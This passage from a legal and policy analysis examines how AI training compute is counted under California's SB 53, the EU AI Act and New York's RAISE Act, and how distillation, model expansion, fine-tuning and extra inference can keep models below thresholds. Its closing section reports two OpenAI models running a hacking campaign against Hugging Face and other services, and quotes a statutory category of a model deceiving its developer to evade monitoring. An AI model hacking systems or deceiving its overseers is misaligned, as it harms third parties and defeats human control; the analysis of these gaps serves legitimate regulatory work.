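The case for counting the abandoned runs is weaker. A second company that avoided the mistake would have used 2×10^25 fewer operations and ended up with the same model, so including the failures makes the total a worse guide to capability. Counting them would also penalise the less experienced team. But ignoring every abandoned run would give developers a reason to describe useful work as a failure. The Commission's treatment is hard to apply consistently because it counts rejected samples when a provider keeps the best of a batch, but leaves out failed data-generation experiments whose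 results the provider discards. A drafter could count all the alternatives from which the developer selected the final model or its data, and exclude runs that crashed and left nothing behind.

### Text that a model writes while it is training

The ledger's figure for reinforcement learning also depends on whether the compute a model uses to attempt tasks counts as training compute. In each round, the model writes attempts at a task, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters according to their scores. Only the adjustment changes the model. Writing the attempts is inference, the same arithmetic the model does when it answers a customer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference. If a developer can classify the attempts as inference, the compute used to write them is left out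 of the count.

Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains on everything the model generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations, or about 0.6×10^25 of the 2.5×10^25 in the ledger. Leaving it out would reduce the EU-style total from 1.05×10^26 to 9.9×10^25, just below the threshold. If the model generates eight attempts of equal length and the developer trains on only one, generation takes sixteen operations for every six used for training, or 73% of the operations. Leaving generation out would then reduce the total to about 8.7×10^25.

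Researchers have no settled convention for counting training compute that a court could adopt. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares training methods by the operations used to update the models and states that "generation is not included". *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, leaves reinforcement learning out of its own compute estimate and warns that the stages counted differ among the models in its chart. Both choices are disclosed and reasonable for a research paper, but a company could cite either as accepted practice.

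The legal texts support counting the compute used to generate attempts. SB 53 includes computing "for" reinforcement learning, which cannot happen without the attempts. The EU guidelines do not mention the attempts, but these are private synthetic data, so the rule that counts discarded samples should apply.

It is less clear whether the compute used to score a model's answers during training counts. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters trained a model for legal, tax and news work. Other language models scored many of its answers, and just extracting the factual claims from each answer took several calls to a scoring model. The EU guidelines exclude the compute used to train a reward model and do not mention the compute used to run one. Under the general rule, the compute used to run one should probably count, since the scores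 determine what the model learns.

Conversations with customers are the hardest case. A company may answer a billion questions and later train on the records. It would have answered them anyway, so generating the answers seems to be ordinary inference, and only the later update seems to be training. The test could be whether the company generated the text mainly to train on it. Outsiders find purpose hard to check, but product logs and payment records would usually be enough to establish it.

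### A frontier model without a frontier developer

SB 53 counts operations twice, first to decide whether a model is a frontier model and then to decide whether anyone is its frontier developer. A frontier developer must have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" threshold-level compute, so the second count measures that person's own compute.

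Suppose Firm A trains a model with 6×10^25 operations and licenses it to Firm B, an unrelated company that trains it further with another 6×10^25. The original run and B's modifications total 1.2×10^26 operations, so the result is a frontier model. But each firm has used only 6×10^25, so on the most natural reading neither is a frontier developer. Nobody then has to publish a transparency report on the model or tell California if it causes a critical safety incident.

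The state could answer that the personal clause refers back to the definition of a frontier model, whose counting sentence includes the original training run regardless of who performed it. B would then "use" A's operations by building on them. But on that reading, "has used" would add nothing once training was finished, because every frontier model has passed the threshold by definition, and courts prefer readings that give each phrase some effect. The clause as a whole would still have a little effect, since "intends to use" covers developers whose runs have only begun.

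Two other texts support the personal reading because they describe what the company does rather than what it has acquired. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill's targets as "those who harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power". The statute directs the California Department of Technology to recommend updates so that "frontier developer" covers developers "who are themselves at the frontier" of AI development.

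New York and Illinois would reach a different result if A and B had planned the sequence together, because both states treat people acting in concert as one person. Casper and colleagues similarly define a developer to include several legal entities in a formal partnership, so that partners can't divide a project by handing over half-trained weights. Neither definition covers the case where A publishes its model and B downloads it without speaking to A.

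Now suppose that A and B are subsidiaries of one parent. SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person that controls another, is under its control, or shares a controller with it, so A and B are affiliates. The definition of a large frontier developer counts the revenue of a developer "together with its affiliates", but the definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention affiliates. When a legislature includes a phrase in one definition and leaves it out of the next, courts usually assume the omission was deliberate. A group with $50 billion in revenue could therefore argue that neither subsidiary is a frontier developer, and that the revenue test never applies because only a frontier developer can be a large frontier developer.

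That argument is weaker for a corporate group than for unrelated companies. The parent is also a person, and if it planned both runs and paid for the chips, the state can argue that it used all 1.2×10^26 operations through its subsidiaries. The instruction to construe the act liberally would help the state. The group would have a better chance if each subsidiary had its own budget and management and made its own decision to train. Few companies would run their most important project that way just to avoid publishing documents, but the legislature could have avoided the dispute by repeating the words about affiliates.

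### Whether Airbnb could become a frontier developer

In the Lawfare article *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) worries about the opposite error. Airbnb extensively uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Curl argues that if the law counts all the compute behind a model, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer just by fine-tuning Qwen for customer service.

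Suppose Airbnb uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune a Qwen model that took 1.5×10^26 operations to train. The result may well be a frontier model, but Airbnb has used only a ten-thousandth of the threshold, so it doesn't meet the condition that the person must have used the threshold amount of compute. Curl discusses the cumulative count for models but not this condition. The condition answers the worry about Airbnb unless a court attributes Alibaba's operations to Airbnb.

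The same condition makes Curl's other worry more serious. Companies such as Cursor and Harvey, which make AI tools for programmers and lawyers, could offer products near the frontier by training open models further, without using 10^26 operations themselves. Curl proposes counting all the compute behind a model but restricting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would leave out Airbnb, but a company such as a legal publisher with three dozen AI engineers would have trouble deciding whether it qualified.

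Thomson Reuters is such a publisher. Its team started from Qwen3.5-397B and produced a model that averaged 78.5% on the company's own tests, many of them legal, compared with 73.0% for the original Qwen model and 79.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues report that the team never had more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips and that the final run lasted three weeks. Each chip can perform about 2.25×10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so even at full speed the run could not have exceeded about 1.5×10^24 operations. At a third of that speed, which is more realistic, the total is about 5×10^23 operations.

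Alibaba has not published a total for the original model. The model uses 17 billion parameters per token, and *Limite 1B* assumes that the Qwen3.5 models learned from 36 trillion tokens. Six times 17 billion times 36 trillion is about 3.7×10^24 operations. Adding Thomson Reuters' work brings the total to about 4.2×10^24, less than a twentieth of the American threshold and less than half the EU's. On this estimate, the choice between a personal and a cumulative count makes no difference to Thomson Reuters. It will matter when companies can download open models that took 10^26 operations or more, and a cumulative count could then be hard to apply if developers, like Alibaba, don't publish their totals.

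### The EU's one-third rule

The EU guidelines make an outside modifier a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, because the European Commission expects a modification that large to change the model significantly, in ways the original provider could not have foreseen in its risk assessment. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and limits their documentation to their changes and the new data they used.

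This deals well with the two unaffiliated firms. A's 6×10^25 operations are above the EU threshold, so A is the provider of a model that the law presumes to have high-impact capabilities. B's limit is a third of A's total, or 2×10^25, and B has used three times that limit. B therefore becomes a provider too and must notify the Commission, assess the modified model's systemic risks and reduce them. Airbnb and, on the estimates above, Thomson Reuters would remain below their limits. Thomson Reuters's limit would be about 1.2×10^24, more than twice what the company probably used.

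A company that fine-tunes a model through the original provider's online service may not count as the modifier. The guidelines treat control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who modified the model, and the company never receives them.

But a relative limit can leave a model above the threshold without a responsible provider. Suppose a company releases a model that took 8×10^24 operations to train, and an unconnected company adds 2.5×10^24. The addition is less than a third of the original, so the second company is not a provider under the criterion. The total is 1.05×10^25, which is enough for the presumption. The first company did not make the final model, and the guidelines do not specify who should notify the Commission.

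A series of modifications could add much more compute. If three companies in turn each add 30% to the training compute of the model they receive, the final total is 1.3×1.3×1.3, or 2.2 times the original, and none of them has passed the one-third limit. A model that began at 6×10^25 operations would end at 1.3×10^26. The Commission has some protection, because it calls the one-third test indicative and the deciding test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It could apply the deciding test to the third company, but it would have to show what that company's training had changed.

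SB 53's wording creates a similar problem for chains of developers, because it counts the original run and the modifications that "the developer" applies. If A trains a model with 6×10^25 operations and B and then C each add 3×10^25, C can argue that B's share belongs in neither category, which would leave the total at 9×10^25. The state would again rely on "shall include" to count B's share. Even if the state succeeded, C would not have used 10^26 operations itself.

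### A counting clause and the records behind it

A better rule would count everything that went into the model, then ask separately whether the company contributed enough to bear the duties. A legislature that kept the 10^26 threshold might write:

> "Training compute" means all arithmetic operations, of any numerical type, that anyone performed to adjust the parameters of the model or of any model from which its weights descend, or to generate, select or score material for that training. It includes operations spent on alternative versions from which a developer chose the model or its data. It excludes operations that chips repeated only to save memory. "Frontier developer" means a person who trains a foundation model with training compute greater than 10^26 operations and who, together with its affiliates and anyone acting in concert with it, contributed at least 10^25 of those operations.

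The legislature would also need SB 53's language about companies that have started a run and intend to finish it. Under this clause, the company with the ledger has a total of 1.05×10^26 operations and is a frontier developer. Firm B, which contributed 6×10^25 operations to a model of 1.2×10^26, is also one, whether or not it is affiliated with A. Airbnb contributed 10^22 and is not one, so the law doesn't need to test what business a company is in. A company would know its own contribution before it began, although it might have to estimate the compute behind an open model. The regulator could publish estimates for the largest open models and let companies rely on them.

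The floor of 10^25 is a compromise. A chain of companies that each contributed slightly less could still build a frontier model without any of them being covered, though starting from nothing would take at least eleven companies. A company that started from an open model already above 10^26 could produce an uncovered modification with one small contribution. The same risk existed under SB 1047, which set a higher floor of 3×10^25 for fine-tuning. The clause counts the compute a teacher model uses to generate material, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Including the teacher's training would close the DeepSeek loophole, but companies that buy outputs from a commercial model would seldom know the figure, and a popular teacher's compute would count toward the totals of thousands of student models.

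Under any counting rule, the regulator has to be able to see how a company reached its total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing regimes rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. SB 53 does not even require developers to state training compute in the transparency report. The EU requires a provider that passes the threshold to report its estimate to two significant figures and explain how it calculated the figure, but a provider whose own count stays below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission.

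A law could require every developer over, say, half the threshold to file a confidential ledger like the one above, listing each use of compute and the reason for each exclusion. The regulator could then see which companies were outside the law only because of a disputed line, and if the legislature changed the counting rule, it could recalculate the totals without a new investigation. It could also compare the ledger with the capacity of the data centres the company used. If the declared training, recomputation and customer service add up to 60% of what the chips could have done, but the chips were busy 90% of the time according to the records, the company would need to explain the difference.

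## Testing a draft against cheaper ways to reach the same capability

A counting rule includes only operations that were actually performed. If a developer finds a way to build the same model with a third of the operations, an honest and complete count may fall below the threshold. To test a draft for this weakness, a drafter can take a model that the law should clearly cover, such as one that would ordinarily need 3×10^26 operations, and calculate its total under each known method of saving training compute.

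Pistillo and Villalobos examined four such methods: heavy fine-tuning, reusing an existing model, model expansion, and using more compute for each answer. Writing at the end of 2024, they acknowledged that their estimates came from experiments designed for other purposes. Most of those experiments used models far smaller than today's frontier models.

### Heavy fine-tuning

A model trained with 9×10^25 operations and then fine-tuned on general data with another 9×10^25 stays under a threshold of 10^26 if the law counts only the original run. Executive Order 14110 left that possibility open, but SB 53 and the AI Act also count the fine-tuning, at least when the same developer does both stages.

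Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that regulators count fine-tuning compute only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or over several, because at that point the developer is in effect retraining the model. They did not want to count all fine-tuning because it usually added very little compute and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

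The 15% comes from a scaling law, not from tests of fine-tuned models. In DeepMind's 2022 *Chinchilla* study, loss varied by about 1% by chance, so Pistillo and Villalobos require a 2% improvement before they treat it as real. They assume loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.15. A 2% reduction then requires 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times the original compute, and they round the extra 14.4% up to 15%. This figure depends heavily on the exponent. With the −0.05 from OpenAI's earlier scaling law, the same improvement would require about 50% more compute than the original, instead of 15%.

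Fine-tuning on well-chosen data can produce larger gains with less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos chart three families of models, each fine-tuned with less than 10% of the original compute, to show that fine-tuning can make a large difference on narrow tasks. They also cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. More recently, Thomson Reuters built a legal model from Qwen. By the rough estimates given earlier, it gained more than five percentage points on the company's own tests with about 14% more compute.

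An exemption for anything under 15% is therefore too generous. A developer could add 14% to a model of 9.9×10^25 operations, reach 1.13×10^26 and remain outside the law. Counting all fine-tuning, as California does, is simpler. It hardly burdens people who make small adjustments, because adding 1% to a small model leaves it far below 10^26. A percentage test is more useful for deciding when an outside company that modifies a model takes on its own duties, which is the purpose of the EU's one-third test.

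### Reusing a model that already exists

In distillation, the student model can train on text its teacher wrote, or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than a single correct answer. Two related methods are used for models that learn by trial and error. Kickstarting uses trained models as teachers but lets the student surpass them, and reincarnation uses earlier models to speed up the training of a new one. A compute threshold misses the student because much of the compute behind its abilities was counted in the teacher's total.

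Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation reduces compute by up to about tenfold. Some of their evidence is about model size. Orca, a student of GPT-4 and ChatGPT, had only 13 billion parameters, and TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, BERT. Other evidence is about training steps, with one kickstarted model matching a model trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. They assume that a model ten times smaller needs ten times less compute. But a student that much smaller has often lost some of its teacher's abilities, so the evidence about size doesn't quite show a saving at equal capability. The one chart in their paper that compares distilled and ordinary models at equal performance shows a 60% saving, or a factor of 2.5.

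The size of the saving determines whether California's law still covers the model in the test case. A tenfold saving reduces its training compute from 3×10^26 operations to 3×10^25, which is below California's threshold but above the EU's. A 60% saving reduces it only to 1.2×10^26, which is still above both thresholds.

More recent evidence points somewhere between the two. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation probably lets a developer get close to the frontier with several times less compute, but doubts that the saving reaches tenfold across a broad range of abilities. When DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller Qwen models, the smaller models matched others on a mathematics benchmark with at most a hundredth of the pre-training compute, but on graduate-level science questions the saving was only severalfold.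 *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that training on a stronger model's outputs gives a model a good start in reasoning, but argues that people have oversold the effect and that distillation is far from the main source of progress at Chinese laboratories.

For a law about catastrophic risk, how much distillation helps with specific capabilities may matter more than how much it helps overall. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as very uneven, with massive gains in some capabilities, particularly for a laboratory without its own training pipeline for them. A distilled model could be well behind the frontier in general knowledge and still match the model it learned from at finding security flaws.

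How much distillation saves also depends on whose operations count. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, split the compute into three parts: training the student, running the teacher to produce its predictions, and training the teacher. With the approximations used earlier for training a model and generating text with it, the total is

6 × student parameters × student tokens + 2 × teacher parameters × student tokens + 6 × teacher parameters × teacher tokens.

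A teacher with a trillion parameters might be trained on 50 trillion tokens, and a student with 100 billion parameters might then learn from the teacher's predictions on 20 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 1.2×10^25 operations, and running the teacher takes another 4×10^25, more than three times as much. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) likewise states that the teacher's part accounts for most of the compute. Training the teacher took 3×10^26. The student's total is 1.2×10^25 if the law counts only the student's training, 5.2×10^25 if it also counts running the teacher, and 3.5×10^26 if it counts training the teacher as well. Only the last total is above the American threshold.

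Busbridge and colleagues trained student and teacher models of up to 12.6 billion parameters and found that distillation beats ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only up to a certain amount of compute. When they included the compute used to train the teacher, ordinary training always gave a better student for the same total. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues counted the compute used to run the teacher but not to train it. Their small language models needed less data with distillation, but more compute in two of three set-ups. Distilling a reasoning model takes extra compute because its worked solutions are long. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) finds that they are 5 to 20 times longer than ordinary training answers, and that training a larger model conventionally is usually about as good a use of the same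 compute.

Distillation therefore moves operations out of the student's total more than it eliminates them. The counting clause drafted earlier recovers some of them by including the teacher's predictions. The EU's guidelines let a provider leave out the training of a separate teacher. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) states that a distilled model's count includes the compute of the original model, but that applies to a variant that keeps the original's weights in compressed form.

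Pistillo and Villalobos propose two rules. One would cover a student model whenever its teacher is above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. The other would divide the threshold by ten for any model that uses these methods, lowering it to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU.

The second rule has lost most of its purpose since then, because distillation has become a normal stage of training. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds it in the published training recipes of DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and several others. If nearly every leading model qualifies for the lower threshold, the legislature might as well adopt 10^25 for all of them and avoid arguments about what counts as distillation.

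### Growing a small model into a larger one

In model expansion, a developer takes a small trained model, adds parameters that are either derived from the existing ones or set separately, and then trains the enlarged model. It learns faster than a model of the same size trained from scratch, because part of it is already trained.

Pistillo and Villalobos collected savings of 20% to 76% from several papers. The top figure, 76.4%, is for DeiT-B, an image classifier. The same method saved 59.9% on a small GPT model and 39.2% on BERT-Base, and another method saved only 22.5% on GPT-2 Medium. These models are all tiny by current standards and their results vary widely, so we can't apply the range to a frontier model with much confidence.

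A model that would ordinarily take 2×10^26 operations falls below the American threshold only if expansion saves more than half of them. With a 20% saving, it would take 1.6×10^26 and remain covered. With a 76% saving, it would take 4.8×10^25 and fall below that threshold. Falling below the EU's threshold would require a saving of more than 95%.

A developer could also use expansion to exploit a rule that counts each training stage separately. If the developer uses 6×10^25 operations on the small model and 7×10^25 on the enlarged one, neither stage exceeds 10^26, but together they reach 1.3×10^26. SB 53 counts "other material modifications" to an earlier model, and the EU counts the compute behind inherited weights, so both laws should add the stages together, although expansion would still reduce the total compute needed.

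To offset the compute saved by expansion, Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the American threshold for expanded models to 5×10^25, or to 2×10^25 on a cautious view, with a tenth of each figure for the EU. A fixed discount is poorly suited to a saving that varies so much. A developer who used 6×10^25 operations and a method that saved 20% has built the equivalent of an ordinary 7.5×10^25 model. The discounted threshold of 5×10^25 would cover that model, but the law would not cover an equally capable one trained from scratch. The discount also gives developers a reason not to call their method expansion. They would have some room to avoid the label because expansion has many variants, including sparse upcycling, which the Center for Data Innovation lists among the ways to reach high capability without a large training run.

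### Using more compute for each answer

A developer can also train a smaller model and use more computation on each request. The model can reason at greater length, or it can generate many answers and the developer's software can pick the best. A developer can also combine several models. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes an experiment in which a combination of six openly available models beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a benchmark of answers to general instructions.

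Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute for an answer can make up for about a hundredfold reduction in training compute. Beyond that, the gains usually level off, except in mathematics and programming, where using 100,000 to a million times the normal compute can make up for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold reduction. The estimate comes from a 2023 Epoch AI analysis that Villalobos co-wrote. In one of the data sets they chart, taking ten times as many samples improved mathematics results as much as training with five times the compute.

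If training compute can be cut a hundredfold, the 3×10^26 model needs only 3×10^24 operations and escapes both thresholds, but its developer must use more compute on every answer. Pistillo and Villalobos put the normal inference compute of a 10^24 model at about 10^11 operations, which is roughly what a model of that size needs for one token, and this amount rises with the square root of training compute. A 10^26 model would therefore use about 10^12 operations per token. If the smaller model needs 1,000 times its normal amount to match the larger one, it uses 10^14. The developer saves about 10^26 operations in training but uses about 10^14 more on each token, so the extra inference compute cancels the saving after about 10^12 tokens, or a billion answers of a thousand tokens each.

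A popular assistant would pass that point quickly, which supports Pistillo and Villalobos's view that this method may be an uneconomic way to avoid the law. The calculation is less reassuring when a company uses a model only for its own research, or when an attacker needs just one good answer.

Their counting rule would convert the extra inference into training compute. If a developer took a model trained with 10^24 operations and raised its inference compute from 10^11 to 10^14 operations, the rule would treat the model as if it had been trained with 10^26. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) similarly proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, which it calls imperfect.

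Either formula would make a poor differentia. Many products let the customer choose how long the model runs before answering, so the same weights could be a frontier model for one customer and not for another. A statute could use the highest setting the developer offers, but customers can go beyond it by asking the same question a thousand times and selecting the best answer. Once the weights are public, the developer has no control over how the model is run. If the law counted whatever anyone could do with a model, it would cover every model above about a hundredth of the threshold.

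Inference compute fits better in the capability test, where an evaluator can run the model at high effort and record what it achieves. Legislators could also put duties on whoever operates the model. *Beyond Training* assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. But it assumes a cooperative operator and rates none of the twenty as adequate against a highly capable state.

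### What the savings do to each threshold

The table applies these estimates to the test case. The largest ordinary run that a method can replace without crossing a threshold equals the threshold divided by the share of compute the method still needs.

| Method and saving | New total for a 3×10^26 model | Largest ordinary run replaceable within 10^26 | Largest ordinary run replaceable within 10^25 |
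|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion, 20% | 2.4×10^26 | 1.25×10^26 | 1.25×10^25 |
| Expansion, 50% | 1.5×10^26 | 2×10^26 | 2×10^25 |
| Distillation, 60% | 1.2×10^26 | 2.5×10^26 | 2.5×10^25 |
| Expansion, 76% | 7.2×10^25 | 4.2×10^26 | 4.2×10^25 |
| Distillation, tenfold | 3×10^25 | 10^27 | 10^26 |
| More inference, hundredfold | 3×10^24 | 10^28 | 10^27 |

Fine-tuning has no row because it saves nothing once the law counts it. A developer can also combine methods. If expansion saved half the operations and distillation then saved 60% of the rest, the test model would need 6×10^25. The true figure would probably be higher, since both methods draw on earlier training and may save some of the same operations.

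A law with a threshold of 10^25 still covers any model that would ordinarily have taken more than 10^26, as long as the compute saving is less than tenfold. According to Epoch AI's assessment, this margin is enough for distillation in general, but not for narrow skills. This is a good argument for a single lower threshold over separate discounts for each method, because the regulator would not have to find out which methods a developer used or agree with the developer on how much compute they saved.

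### When duties on the source model are enough

A legislature might accept some of these escapes if the method always required a covered model somewhere in the chain, because that model's developer would already have duties. Expansion, heavy fine-tuning and extra inference don't require one. The small model at the start of an expansion may be far below the threshold (in one example that Pistillo and Villalobos chart, training it took 1% of the total compute). The earlier model used in heavy fine-tuning can also be well below the threshold, and extra inference needs no second model.

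A distilled model that reaches the frontier has usually learned from a teacher model near the frontier, and someone had to train that teacher. If one American company trains both, and the teacher took 3×10^26 operations, the company is a frontier developer under SB 53 even if it never sells the teacher. Its framework must cover its internal use of the teacher. But it does not have to publish a transparency report on the student, even though the public will use the student, which might not refuse the same requests as the teacher.

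The EU's law is weaker here, because a company can keep the teacher off the EU market and leave the teacher's training compute out of the student's total. Harned notes that the Commission could still classify the student on benchmark evidence under Article 51(1)(a), but it would first have to notice the student and test it.

Duties on the source model do less when another developer trains the student. Epoch AI mentions Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had trained on Claude's outputs. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Moonshot AI faced similar accusations in July 2026 over Kimi K3, which the company claimed was on a par with leading Western models. A law can require the teacher's developer to look for and block large-scale copying of outputs, which the developer has commercial reasons to do anyway.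 But it cannot make that developer test or secure someone else's student model. If the teacher's weights are public, the developer cannot block access to the teacher either.

The teacher model may also fall below the threshold. By McCandlish's account, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below California's. A student distilled from one of those models does not come from a model covered by California law, so duties on the source model work only if the threshold is low enough to include the best teachers.

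### New York's clause on distilled models

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original text of the RAISE Act, addressed this directly by defining two kinds of frontier model. The first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second was a model produced by "applying knowledge distillation" to a model of the first kind, if the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

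The dollar figure translates into a low compute threshold. Harned quotes an estimate by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark that 10^25 operations cost $7 million to $10 million, so $5 million would have bought about 5×10^24 to 7×10^24. A student trained with 3×10^25 operations would have cost $21 million to $30 million and counted as a frontier model under New York's law, despite using less than a third of the main compute threshold. A student trained with 4×10^24 would not have counted, because it would have cost less than $5 million.

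But the Act put its duties only on a "large developer", meaning one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A company that used 3×10^26 operations to train a teacher model and then trained a student from it would normally have met this test, and would have needed a written safety protocol before releasing the student. A second company that distilled the same teacher for $25 million would also have made a frontier model, but would have had no duties because it was not a large developer. The clause would therefore normally have covered companies that distilled their own models, but rivals only if their total spending passed $100 million.

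The definition of distillation had gaps of its own. It required a "supervised learning technique" in which a larger model, or its output, trains a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Each part of that gives a developer something to dispute:

- The teacher had to be larger. In many of the 2026 recipes that Hugging Face describes, the teachers are specialist versions of the same base model and the same size as the student.
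- The technique had to be supervised learning. In newer methods the student writes its own answers and the teacher grades every token, which a developer could describe as reinforcement learning.
- The teacher had to be a frontier model of the first kind. A student of a student would have escaped, at least on a literal reading, because its immediate teacher was a frontier model only of the second kind.
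- The $5 million covered only the "final training run", so a developer could leave out what it had spent beforehand on having the teacher write the training text.

The original Act also required large developers to describe in their safety protocols how they tested whether their models could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm.

Governor Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 with a memorandum that, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, criticized broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) records that the amendments of March 2026 removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million cost condition. The testing duty was also removed, as the New York State Senate's 2026 text lists no equivalent among the required contents of a developer's framework. The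 new counting rule does not make up for the loss, because it adds later changes to "a preceding foundation model". A student model that starts with fresh weights has no preceding model in that sense, so its total excludes the teacher's operations.

A legislature that wanted to restore the clause could write:

> "Frontier model" also means a foundation model trained on material that a frontier model generated or scored, if its training compute exceeds 5×10^24 operations and its capabilities are comparable to those of that frontier model in any area of catastrophic risk.

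This wording does not depend on the models' relative size or on the name of the technique. It also covers a student's student, because the first student is a "frontier model". A test based on the amount of distilled data would be easier to apply but would miss too many cases. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a tiny fraction of a large model's pre-training data. The definition of "frontier developer" would have to change too, because it currently requires a person to have used more than 10^26 operations.

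Under this clause, a developer could not be sure of its legal status until someone had tested the student, and a regulator would need evidence of where the training material came from. The clause would also not cover a student whose teacher was below the main threshold. With that threshold at 10^26, a developer could use the Claude models that McCandlish described to train any number of equally capable students, none of which would fall under the law.

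## What has happened to models near the thresholds

On November 30, 2026, David Sacks objected that a threshold of 10^25 operations was about a hundred times too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the leading models at roughly 10^27. Four days later, McCandlish revealed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and its threshold was too high to cover most of the models this leading developer had released that year.

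### What Anthropic disclosed

The disclosure came out of a debate about slowing AI development. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's pre-training loss figures back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that laboratories adopt limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's figures, and McCandlish posted his statement about compute at almost the same time.

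McCandlish did not give a total for any model or name the ones below 10^26, and "most" allows for several above it. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on LessWrong, thought the statement was consistent with totals above 10^26 for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. He guessed that the models below 10^26 were earlier Opus models, from 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0.

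McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, which SB 53 also counts. Synthetic data is still unaccounted for. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the two statements, Kaplan wrote that huge amounts of compute still go into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If other Claude models generated private training text for the models McCandlish had in mind, some of the models trained on it might be above 10^26 under the EU's broader counting rule.

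His statement also covers only released models. Kaplan's charts include three models that Anthropic had not released, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. Anthropic already uses the November model internally. Whether SB 53's duties on internal use apply to it depends on its operation count, which McCandlish did not give.

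If any of Anthropic's models took more than 10^26 operations to train, the company is a large frontier developer under SB 53, though its reporting duties do not cover the Claude models below the threshold. A rival that kept every model below 10^26 would have no duties under SB 53.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan expects that as AI research grows more productive, a developer will be able to stay at the frontier with no single training run above 10^26, even if it does nothing to slow its internal research. He attributes this to better algorithms, which he thinks have driven most of the recent growth in capability. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, so such a developer would use enormous amounts of it, but not in a single run. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test of $1 billion a year in research spending would cover this company, but the three state laws would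 not.

SB 53's findings anticipate a different gap, among smaller companies and models behind the frontier. The Claude models that McCandlish described come from one of the largest developers, and some of them were at the frontier.

### The Hugging Face incident

Two OpenAI models, one public and one unreleased, took 17,600 steps in a hacking campaign from July 9 to July 13, 2026, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis quoting Politico. They got into parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure and into accounts on several other online services before Hugging Face detected them. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks this was a mistake.

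McCandlish blamed the threshold. He said California's Government Operations Agency had found in its November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, that the incident fell outside the law because the law relied on a threshold of 10^26 operations alone.

The threshold may not be the only obstacle, though. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which it defines by four alternatives:

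- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
- a frontier model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

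A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage would probably qualify only under the fourth category. The state would then have to prove that the models had deceived OpenAI, and OpenAI could reply that they had attacked somebody else. A threshold of 10^25 operations might well have made both models frontier models without making the incident reportable. To ensure that similar incidents are reported, the legislature would have to change the definitions of both the incident and the model.

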